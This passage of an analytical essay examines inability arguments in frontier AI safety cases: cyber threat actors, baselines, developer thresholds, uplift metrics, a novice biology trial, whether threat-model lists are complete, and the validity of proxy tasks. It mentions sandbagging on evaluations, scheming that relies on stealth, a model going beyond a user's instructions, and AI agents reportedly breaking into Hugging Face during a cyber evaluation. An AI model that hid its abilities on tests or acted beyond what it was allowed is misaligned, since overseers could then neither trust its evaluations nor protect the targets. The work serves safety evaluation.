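C5.x is the claim that the choice of tasks and the choice of thresholds are the only things that matter about the proxy tasks. How to combine the scores is arguably a third choice that needs its own justification, since the paper warns that combined scores may not reflect the full breadth of a real-world ability.

C8.x is the claim that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's capabilities. The definitions leave a gap here too. Insufficient effort means getting less out of the model than the threat actor foreseeably could. Failing to use a prompting technique that nobody foresaw, and that was published three months after the tests, is neither insufficient effort nor sandbagging. Whether this matters depends on the dates the claim covers, which the template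 does not state.

Goemans and colleagues make a fourth assumption in a footnote. When they break cyber risk down into threat models as an example, they assume that acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. This can fail. If a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious cyberattack, and each of ten threat models has a 1 in 20,000 chance, each is within the limit. But if they rarely coincide, the total is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The same problem arises between risk domains. The template includes a side-claim, C1.X, that the total across domains is acceptable, but treats it as outside its scope. A developer with a numerical limit could divide it among the threat models in advance. With a qualitative threshold like the template's, someone still has to judge the total separately.

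The template is still useful because Goemans and colleagues label its assumptions, which gives a reviewer a short list of places to start. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, and ask how anyone would know that they had identified all the relevant threat models or used enough evaluation setups.

### Three lists of premises compared

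Clymer and colleagues set out the standard inability argument in six parts, without a tree:

1. A red team has identified strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the unacceptable outcome if the systems were unrestricted.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out those strategies.
3. The systems fail the tasks even after fine-tuning.
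4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant capabilities.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Balesni and colleagues begin with a graph of how the relevant capabilities depend on one another. Evaluators then design tasks for the capabilities, estimate the probability that the model can solve each task, and combine the estimates. In practice, most evaluators skip some of these steps and never draw the graph. The graph comes closer than the other two structures to showing the steps on each route, but its arrows can mean either dependency or influence. An author who wants to use a missing capability as a bottleneck therefore has to say whether the harm requires that capability or is only helped by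 it.

The table compares what each source states. The entries for Balesni and colleagues cover their four general assumptions and the additional one about scheming.

| Premise | Goemans and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues | Balesni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | Stated in each threat model | Stated under part 6: likely attackers, their resources and motivation | The AI system is the actor; misuse is out of scope |
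| Complete list of routes | Stated (C3.x), but C2.x is unsupported | Weaker premise: the red team is competitive with attackers | Stated for capabilities |
| The missing ability is necessary for the harm | Implied by the claim that the tasks are adequate (C4.x) | Implied by part 2 | Stated for scheming only |
| Tests for every relevant ability | No separate claim | No separate claim | Stated |
| Tasks represent the real activity | Stated (C5.1), but C5.x is unsupported | Stated in part 2 | Stated |
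| Baseline and threshold | Stated (C5.2) | Omitted from the six parts | Omitted |
| Sufficient elicitation | Stated (C7.x), but C8.x is unsupported | Stated in parts 3 and 4 | Stated, including no sandbagging |
| Every date in the window | Omitted for conventional attacks | Stated in part 5 | Partly: testers may forecast better elicitation |
| Acceptable total risk | Presumed within cyber risk; stated across domains (C1.X) | Left to the wider safety case | Omitted |

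No source states every premise, so an author who follows only one will leave gaps. For the cyber example, the template by Goemans and colleagues is the best starting point because it includes a human actor and a baseline, but it needs a premise about dates, like the one in part 5. The six parts need more adapting because they require the AI systems to fail the proxy tasks, and in a misuse case the person and the model have to fail them together.

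The sources also disagree about how complete the list of routes has to be. Balesni and colleagues ask for all the relevant capabilities but concede that no agreed procedure ensures this. Clymer and colleagues assume that a red team will miss some strategies and ask only that it match the attackers. For misuse, the weaker premise is enough in principle, because a route that no attacker finds does no damage. But a red team with a few weeks to work has to match everyone who will look for a route during the whole window.

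An argument can state all its premises and still contain mistakes in reasoning. The checklist for cyber inability arguments in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns against using "uplift" in a stricter sense near the top of the tree than further down. In the cyber example, a decision-maker might take the top claim to mean that the model gives amateurs no significant help, while the tests show only that no amateur reached an apprentice's score. The checklist also covers circular reasoning, such as citing an evaluation whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. If the designers left out harder tasks because they thought no model could do them, the results don't show whether this model can.

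## Naming the threat actor, the resources and the baseline

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help cause a serious cyberattack. The model might greatly help a data analyst with no security background but give no help to a government hacking unit. Even for the analyst, it might be much more helpful than a textbook but no more helpful than last year's chatbot. Because the claim can be true for some combinations of user and comparison and false for others, it is neither true nor false until the developer specifies who is using the model, what resources they have, and what they could have done without it.

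### Skill, money, time and team size

Each threat model in the cyber template combines an actor, a type of attack and a target. For the actor, Goemans and colleagues rank seven tiers:

| Tier | Skill | Money and time for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Little or no security knowledge but some technical skill, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
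| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience, or a less-skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of experience and a technical specialism | Up to $1,000, no time given |
| Cybersecurity expert | No definition | No definition |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Many staff with expertise across the field | $1 million to $10 million and several months |
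| Well-resourced nation state | Expertise across the field, plus custom-built systems | $10 million to $1 billion and years |

The bottom three tiers have the same money and time and differ only in skill. This makes testing easier, because an evaluator can give everyone the same budget and compare scores. But some plausible attackers are missing from the list, such as an amateur with $50,000, or five friends who work on an attack for a year. The author has to either exclude these attackers from the claim or explain why the tests cover them.

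A richer actor does not always make the claim harder to defend, because the claim depends on the difference between what the actor can do with the model and without it. The amateur with $50,000 can run the model for longer and pay for better tools, but can also hire an apprentice, which would help even without the model. A larger team also changes both sides of the comparison, since one member may already have the skill that the others lack.

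Under the template, only a move to a higher tier counts as uplift. Evaluators can test for such a move by comparing the assisted non-expert's score with an apprentice's. But there is no tier above the well-resourced nation state, so no model could uplift one, however capable the model was. The tiers are also unevenly spaced. A nation state's advantage over a lone expert comes partly from money and staff, and it's unclear how much of that a model would have to replace for the expert to move up a tier. Raising a disgruntled worker to the level of a data analyst counts as uplift even if data analysts pose little danger. An author who uses the tiers should therefore say which moves would be unacceptable.

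Tiers also measure how sophisticated attacks are, not how many there are. If a model let an apprentice carry out fifty apprentice-level attacks in the time one used to take, the apprentice would stay in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

### Access to the model, and the target

An inability claim has to hold without safeguards, so the author can't assume the actor is limited to a chat window. Goemans and colleagues point out that someone with technical skills could use off-the-shelf software to build an agent (a program in which the model takes actions by itself), and that the agent might be more capable than the same person chatting with the model. A data analyst could plausibly build one. An experiment in which non-experts only chat with the model would then miss one of the main ways the named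 actor could use it.

Access to the weights matters mainly because it lets the actor fine-tune the model, and how much fine-tuning the testers should do depends on the actor. For a less sophisticated actor, Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough. A nation state might fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities the testers have never seen, so the testers' own fine-tuning would be weaker evidence. A budget of $1,000 prevents the non-expert in the cyber example from doing a large training run, but not from downloading a version that somebody else has trained. The safety case should therefore list what the actor could obtain as well as what the actor could make.

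The choice of target can also reverse the conclusion. A model might help an amateur break into a dentist's office and be useless against an electricity grid. Goemans and colleagues distinguish critical national infrastructure, which includes energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications, from "soft targets", which are everything else. They also have a category for infrastructure whose owners continuously update its defences. The sector alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be, since a small water company may have weaker security than a bank. Describing the target's defences and then choosing test tasks with similar ones is safer.

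### What the actor could do without the model

The baseline needs both a list of tools and a date. The cyber template is inconsistent about the tools. It defines the non-expert and the apprentice as having access to commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools. But Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the score thresholds by measuring how people in these tiers perform with internet search alone.

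This inconsistency could decide the result. Imagine that an apprentice solves 60% of the tasks using internet search and 75% using commercial AI models, and that a non-expert using the new model solves 65%. The new model provides uplift if the baseline is the apprentice with internet search, but not if it is the apprentice with AI. The internet-only comparison measures what AI as a whole has done for the non-expert. To find out what the new model adds, the evaluator would also have to test non-experts with the AI tools they already have, because if they already solve 65% with those, the new model adds nothing.

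The baseline's date matters because the available tools keep improving. With a moving baseline, the developer compares each new model with whatever tools exist when it is assessed. Suppose a model may raise the threat actor's chance of success by at most one percentage point, and each year's model adds 0.8 points to what was possible the year before. Every model passes, yet after five years the chance of success is four points higher than at the start.

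With a fixed baseline, the second model would already be over the limit, at 1.6 points. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative about individual models as AI tools spread. Eventually almost any new model will be over the limit, including one that adds nothing to what the public already has. A developer then needs a separate argument about models that are already released.

### What developers specify in their thresholds

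OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on catastrophic risk, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing kind of risk of severe harm, while one that reaches Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

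OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the most fully specified of the misuse thresholds. A model reaches it if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The model's help is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI chose a date before capable chatbots were widely available, so the spread of AI tools since then does not raise the baseline. The threshold does not specify the novices' money, time or team size, or how much help counts as "meaningful".

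A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI does not specify whose bottlenecks these are or the date on which they have to exist. If another company's tool had already removed a bottleneck, a model with the same ability might not count. OpenAI mentions 2021 as an example date in its criteria for deciding which risks to track, but does not repeat it in this threshold.

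OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, fills one of these gaps. Its second cyber tier is close to the High threshold but specifies uplift to "small organizations". It also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The biological tiers in the same document show the problem with mixing baselines. Tier 1 covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no date given. Tier 2 requires meaningful help to novices compared with the tools of 2021. A model that is no better than today's public AI tools, but much better than anything from 2021, could fit both descriptions.

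OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do by itself. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a high-level goal. The threshold needs no baseline of human performance because it does not measure how much the model adds to somebody's efforts. What a model must do to meet it can still change, because defenders keep hardening their systems and a strategy stops being new once people know about it.

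OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) kept this wording almost unchanged. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was placing a model at this level for the first time. The wording may not last, since the company was reportedly already rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

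An earlier threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current threshold for known weapons, CB-1, keeps the same actor, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions. CB-1 covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Neither wording includes a baseline, so "significantly help" could mean help compared with a library, a search engine or a rival's model.

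Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3 of the policy, effective May 26, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The old wording concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. On a plain reading, the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model that greatly sped up an expert-backed team without replacing its best specialist would fit only the old wording.

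| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model connected to laboratory equipment | None stated; the threat must be novel if an expert makes it | Partly, as "novel" depends on what is known |
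| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | None stated | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Unclear |
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Small organisations | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Unclear |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | The model, with tools | None needed | Only as defences and known methods change |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | No |
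| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, CB-2 since May 2026 | Not specified in ConductAtlas's description | World-leading specialists, as a standard of ability | Partly, as specialists improve |

The thresholds can still be useful, but whoever writes the safety case has to fill in the gaps. Two developers could both report that a model does not significantly help novices and mean different things, because one compared it with the tools available in 2021 and the other with those available last month.

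### Relative and absolute uplift

Even with the actor and baseline fixed, there are several ways to measure the difference a model makes. Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the rate with the model minus the rate without it.

Imagine 10,000 novices and 100 experts who might attempt the same attack:

| | 10,000 novices | 100 experts |
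|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.4% | 15% |
| Relative uplift | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Absolute uplift | 0.3 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Added successes if everyone tries | 30 (from 10 to 40) | 5 (from 10 to 15) |

The model looks more dangerous in novices' hands when measured by relative uplift, but in experts' hands when measured by absolute uplift. Limiting absolute uplift to one percentage point for everyone would clear the model for novices but not for experts, even though novices account for six times as many added attacks. Under the tier definition, novices would get no uplift if people in the next tier up succeed 1% of the time.

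Relative uplift can mislead in the other direction when the baseline is tiny. If the model raised the novices' success rate from 0.001% to 0.01%, a tenfold increase, it would add less than one success on average even if all 10,000 novices tried.

Added successes are closest to what a decision-maker cares about, but calculating them requires a guess about how many people will try. If only one novice in ten makes an attempt, the novices add 3 successes instead of 30, fewer than the experts would add if all of them tried. More people may also decide an attack is worth trying because of the model. If this raises the number of novices who try from 1,000 to 2,000, the expected successes go from 1 to 8, an increase of 7. One success by an expert may do more damage than several by novices.

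An author can account for the size of each group by setting a separate limit for each. If everyone in both groups tries, tolerating at most five added successes per group would mean a limit of 0.05 percentage points for the novices and 5 percentage points for the experts. Estimates of the number of attempts will be rough, but a single limit for all actors also relies on an assumption about that number, and hides it from the reader.

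### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model virus production. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). Each person worked independently in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

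The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance alone could easily produce a gap this large.

This is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With a baseline of 6.6%, the top of that range is a success rate of about 17%, an increase of almost 11 percentage points. A developer who had promised an increase of no more than one percentage point could not cite this result as proof.

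The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that there was no doubling.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This supports a claim that the models gave novices no very large uplift per task, but not a claim that they gave no uplift.

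People with AI models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A late bottleneck may have stopped both groups, which would support an inability argument. But people who got further might have finished if they'd had more than eight weeks, so the result depends on the time allowed.

The trial provides evidence about a novice working alone with a supplied laboratory, about 156 hours and four hours of training in using AI. It does not cover a team, or someone who first has to obtain the materials. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with better tools built around them. The control group is also an imperfect substitute for a 2021 baseline, because the researchers blocked AI tools, including search-engine summaries, but participants could still use the rest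 of the 2025 internet. Four people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The trial also casts doubt on baselines based on expert judgement, which the cyber template accepts as an alternative to experiments. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence, almost twice the actual rate. Overestimating the baseline makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer had tested only people with AI and taken the baseline from the survey, the models would have appeared to cut success by more than half.

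To demonstrate inability with a trial, a developer should choose the largest acceptable increase in the success rate in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. Ruling out an increase of five points would take about 420 per group. Few developers could run even the smaller trial in a laboratory, so an author who wants a tight limit will usually have to combine trials with evidence about individual steps.

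## Checking that the list of threat models is complete

The laboratory trial with novices measured success on one fixed set of tasks. Even a trial large enough to rule out any uplift on those tasks would provide no evidence about novices who reach the same harm by a different route. Every inability argument has this limit, because testers can only test the routes that somebody thought of. An attacker needs only one route that works, so missing one can make the conclusion false even if every test result is correct.

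The completeness premise is the assumption that the list of threat models omits nothing important. In the cyber example, it assumes that the developer has considered every way a technical non-expert could use the model to attack critical infrastructure at an apprentice's level.

### How complete the list has to be

Balesni and colleagues want safety case writers to identify every relevant capability. They suggest devoting substantial resources to threat modelling, consulting varied experts and updating the list of threat models as new research appears. These steps improve the list but don't show that it is complete, because new AI models may have abilities that nobody anticipated.

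By 2024, developers were already testing frontier models for capabilities related to weapons, persuasion, hacking, autonomy and AI research. Balesni and colleagues added sabotage of AI systems, sabotage of AI research, and persuading powerful individuals to take extreme actions, and said that their additions were not exhaustive either.

Clymer and colleagues' weaker premise requires only that the red team match the likely attackers at finding routes. This can be hard even when the attackers are amateurs. Suppose ten experts search for six weeks, and 5,000 amateurs each search for one week during the year after release. If an expert gets as much done in a week as 50 amateurs, the experts' 60 person-weeks equal 3,000 amateur weeks, which is still less than the amateurs' 5,000. The amateurs will duplicate a lot of one another's work, but they can also share what they find, and only one of them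 has to succeed.

The amateurs can also ask the model for ideas. Clymer and colleagues worry similarly that AI systems acting on their own might devise strategies the red team never considered, and they suggest testing the systems' planning ability to see how likely that is. In a misuse case, the red team should use the model, with its refusals removed, to search for routes, because the attackers will have the model too.

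### Whether testing the easiest threat models is enough

A developer with fifty threat models on its list may not have time to test them all. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones and inferring that an AI model too weak to enable these is unlikely to enable the others.

This assumes that an AI model that gives no uplift on one threat model also gives none on any threat model that people find harder. People's skills often build on one another, so someone who can do long division can almost certainly add, but an AI model might acquire its skills in a different order.

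Suppose there are two threat models for the technical non-expert. In one, the attacker telephones an employee of a water company and talks them into granting access. In the other, the attacker finds an unreported flaw in the source code of the company's control software and exploits it. The success rates below are invented:

| Threat model | Apprentice alone | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with the model |
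|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive an employee by telephone | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Find and exploit an unreported flaw | 5% | 0% | 12% |

The telephone call is easier for people, since both the apprentice and the non-expert succeed at it more often. The model doesn't help with it because it can't keep up a convincing live conversation. The second, more sophisticated attack is hard for people largely because it requires reading hundreds of thousands of lines of code without losing concentration, which the model can do. A developer who tested only the telephone call would conclude that the model was safe, even though it makes a non-expert better than an apprentice at the second attack.

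The RobotCorp safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes related defeaters. One is that an AI may use strategies with no human analogue. Another is that it might succeed by brute force at a task that a person would need to understand in order to do.

The shortcut can fail even if the model's abilities are uniform, because uplift depends on what people can do without the model. If non-experts can already buy an effective phishing kit, no model will give them much uplift at phishing, however capable it is. This problem is most likely with the easiest threat models, so a developer who tests only those could clear a very capable model.

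The shortcut also helps little with threat models missing from the list, because an unlisted threat model might be easier than any the developer tested.

The inference from inability at an easier attack to inability at a harder one works when the harder attack includes every step of the easier one. If the non-expert and the model together cannot complete one of those steps, they cannot complete the harder attack either. An author who wants to use this inference should therefore order threat models by the steps they share rather than by the skill they require.

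If the threat models don't share steps, the author needs evidence that failure on the tested ones predicts failure on the others. Balesni and colleagues accept gaps in a set of tests if a similar condition holds, but warn that ability often doesn't transfer straightforwardly between related tasks. The author can check the prediction against results from earlier AI models. If one of them gave no uplift on a threat model ranked as easier but did on one ranked as harder, the author can't rely on the ranking.

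### The branch for novel attacks

The cyber template's split into conventional and novel attacks is exhaustive if "novel" means "anything that is not conventional". But this doesn't help anyone identify the novel attacks, just as listing the ways into a house as "the doors, the windows and any other way" doesn't help anyone find the other ways in.

Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has foreseen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this a "conundrum" that may apply across frontier AI. The template therefore relies on monitoring, revision of the safety case and withdrawal of the model. Goemans and colleagues want the monitoring to cover the wider threat landscape as well as the model's use, with help from government authorities and industry groups that share threat intelligence.

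A developer could have excellent evidence of all this even if the model were capable of a devastating novel attack. An author who follows the template should therefore say that the case uses an inability argument for conventional attacks and a control argument for novel ones.

The control argument needs its own premises. Someone has to recognise the attack and connect it to the model. The developer has to respond faster than the harm spreads. Goemans and colleagues list the possibility that it can't as a defeater, and they also point out that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. Finally, withdrawing the model has to end the danger, which won't happen if attackers have kept malicious software the model wrote for them.

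A written procedure is weak evidence for these premises, even if the author also puts a number on the remaining risk. The RobotCorp case describes a better test for its coding agent, in which the company would trigger a real alarm and run the take-down. The company would record how long it takes to suspend the agent, whether the quarantine catches everything it should, and how often false alarms occur.

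If the developer publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and monitoring may not catch harm from other people's copies in time. The author then also needs evidence that the model can't carry out novel attacks. The best candidate is evidence that the model lacks a general ability that any attack would require, such as completing a task of more than a few steps on an unfamiliar computer system. This could work for a weak model, but not for one that companies already use as an agent.

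In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues noted that no earlier release of a language model had led to novel cyberattacks. They left autonomous attacks by AI systems to later work because such capabilities were still speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites the incident as a display of stealth and situational awareness. A type of threat that specialists had reasonably set aside became real in less than two years, so a list of threat models needs a date and a revision schedule.

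### Assuming that every route needs a certain ability

Google DeepMind claimed that severe harm always requires both stealth and situational awareness. If that were true, its scheming case would not need a list of routes to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls it surprising that the argument does not prove this claim. The paper checks whether each simplifying assumption that RobotCorp inherited from Google DeepMind is close enough to the truth to rely on. It rejects the assumption that every harmful route requires both abilities and records it as a defeater.

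Google DeepMind offered "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph based on experience with human employees. The reviewers then worked out their own routes to harm. In some, a model weakens the company's defences, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. An author who considers one model at a time could easily miss these routes.

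Routes to harm with more than one cause are also easy to miss. Google DeepMind's safety framework has separate categories for misuse and misalignment, and the reviewers point out that it doesn't cover combinations of the two. In the cyber example, a non-expert might ask for help with a minor intrusion and the model might go much further than asked. The misuse team and the loss-of-control team could each assume that the other had covered this case.

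RobotCorp assigns each mixed scenario to the branch for its dominant cause, but nobody has tested this rule on mixed routes. The project also compared the RobotCorp case with guidance on insider threats from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, and found routes missing from the case, such as the AI making a malicious employee more skilled or helping another malicious actor get into the company's systems. Other authors could do the same with a list from a neighbouring field. For the cyber example, a catalogue of past attacks on water companies would be a good start.

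### Attack methods that governments keep secret

Some routes are missing from the list because the author is not allowed to know about them. Goemans and colleagues note that attack methods may stay undisclosed for national security reasons, and suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. A non-expert is unlikely to know a secret method either, but a model good at finding flaws might rediscover it.

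An agency could run its own tests and tell the developer only whether the model passed. The developer could cite the result, though most readers would have to take it on trust. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers with confidential evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted outside reviewers controlled access. An author without an agency's help should say that the list covers only publicly known methods.

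### Risk cases

Whoever wrote the list will find it hard to notice what is missing, and a reviewer who starts by reading it may overlook the same threats. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who had a similar concern after analysing the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on how a system could fail.

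Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer write a safety case and outside experts write a risk case. Ideally, the two sides would answer each other over several rounds before the evaluators decided. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to write risk cases.

A risk case can be much shorter than the safety case it opposes. In the cyber example, one unlisted route is enough to refute the completeness premise, given evidence that the non-expert could complete every step with the model but not without it.

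The external review of Google DeepMind's case was close to a risk case, because the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. In three "counter-cases", they argued that the evaluations could not establish that the system lacked the abilities, that the case relied too much on human oversight, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation and its processes. They recommend that each reviewer assess the routes alone before the group discusses them, to avoid groupthink. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so they spent part of their time reconstructing information that the company could have supplied.

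If outsiders find no new route, that is evidence of completeness only to the extent that they would have found one if it existed. This depends on their skill, time, access to the unrestricted model and incentives. Balesni and colleagues suggest that red teams testing safeguards should earn more for finding bigger flaws, and the same could apply to people who write risk cases.

### Questions that expose an incomplete list

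- Did anyone outside the company draw up their own list before seeing the developer's?
- Which routes did the author consider and leave out, and why?
- Did the people searching for routes have the unrestricted model to help them?
- Does each untested threat model include a step that the tests showed to be blocked, or does the author merely believe that it is harder?
- On the threat models that the developer tested, was there room for the model to improve on the baseline?
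- Which part of the safety case covers a malicious user whose model exceeds its instructions, or a route that involves two models?
- If the author claims that every route needs a certain ability, what supports this for routes that nobody has listed?
- Would the claim about novel attacks still hold if the developer published the weights?
- Has a government agency tested the model against methods that the author cannot know about?
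- When did the developer last add a threat model to the list, and would the existing tests have covered it?

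## Getting from test scores to what the model could do in the world

Once the developer has a list of threat models, testers need proxy tasks to stand in for the attacks. For the cyber example, Goemans and colleagues propose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. These are easy to grade, and designers can adjust their difficulty. Safety case writers then infer from the model's failure at the exercises that it could not help with the real attack. Some mismatches between the exercises and the attack weaken this inference far more than others.

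### Which way the inference has to run

Let R mean that the non-expert and the model together can do the real task, and let T mean that together they pass the test. An inability argument needs this premise:

R ⇒ T: if they can do the real task, they will pass the test.

Failing the test shows that a model cannot do the real task only if the test is no harder than the real task in any way that matters. The test can be much easier.

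A test meant to show that a capability is present needs the reverse, T ⇒ R, so it must be no easier than the real task. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) warns that a system can pass a benchmark by exploiting statistical regularities in the tasks, and that its score won't distinguish it from a system with the real ability. This problem undermines tests of presence but not inability arguments, because a model that fails even with a shortcut available gives stronger evidence of inability.

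One proxy task that Clymer and colleagues suggest is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. The task stands in for the danger that AI systems survive on the internet by earning money. A model that can't set up the account is unlikely to support itself online, but setting one up is almost no evidence that a model could.

Most tests are easier than reality in some respects and harder in others. A capture-the-flag exercise might differ from an attack on a water company like this:

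| Difference | Which is harder? | Does failure at the exercise still count? |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise is certain to contain a flaw | The attack | Yes |
| Nobody is watching for intruders in the exercise | The attack | Yes |
| The exercise has a two-hour limit, and the attacker has several weeks | The exercise | Less |
| The exercise has one fixed target, and the attacker can look for the worst-defended company | The exercise | Less |
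| The designer made the flaw obscure, and real companies leave well-known flaws unrepaired | The exercise | Less |

An author should go through the differences like this and fix the ones that make the test harder than the real task, for instance by extending the time limit. Adding defenders to make a test more realistic would make a pass stronger evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure would be weaker evidence that it couldn't attack a company without defenders.

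A grader can also make a test harder than the real task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches, which makes failure on the test weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. It also acknowledges that the grader may pass some designs that would not work, so success is weaker evidence of danger.

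The premise R ⇒ T also assumes that the model was trying during the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) points out that a model that has an ability but isn't trying can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

### Coverage, realism and combined scores

When one skill can substitute for another, a safety case author has to test both, unless the tests have shown a bottleneck that every route to harm shares. For example, a non-expert who cannot find unknown flaws with the model's help might still be able to search the internet for control systems that have kept their factory passwords.

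Balesni and colleagues treat realism as a separate requirement and consider some mismatch between tests and real use unavoidable. Tasks that involve other people, large systems or long periods are hard to imitate, and some abilities may show up only when a model deals with millions of people and other AI systems. They recommend larger and more varied sets of tasks, more people designing them, and criticism from outside experts. More tasks help only if they don't all share the same defect, such as a two-hour limit.

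The author also has to combine the scores, and Goemans and colleagues warn that interactions between skills can make a combined score misleading. Suppose a model finds the flaw in 40% of systems and, when somebody points out the flaw, exploits it in 40%. The share of systems it can attack unaided could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how much the systems whose flaws it can find overlap with those whose flaws it can exploit. Unless the testers have measured both skills together, a cautious author has to assume 40%.

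The DNA test result was near the lower end. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that every model tested could produce designs that either assembled correctly or evaded screening, but none reliably did both. Testing the two skills separately would have made the models look more capable than they were.

Skills can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A model might fail to find a flaw by reading code and fail to interpret a scanning tool's output, yet succeed when it can use the output to decide which code to read. Tests of the separate skills would miss this, so the author also needs some tests of the whole task.

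An average score can also hide differences between kinds of exercise. A score of 30% could mean that the model solves about a third of every kind, or all the exercises of one kind and none of the others. In the second case, the model could carry out an attack that needs only that kind of skill.

### Setting the pass mark

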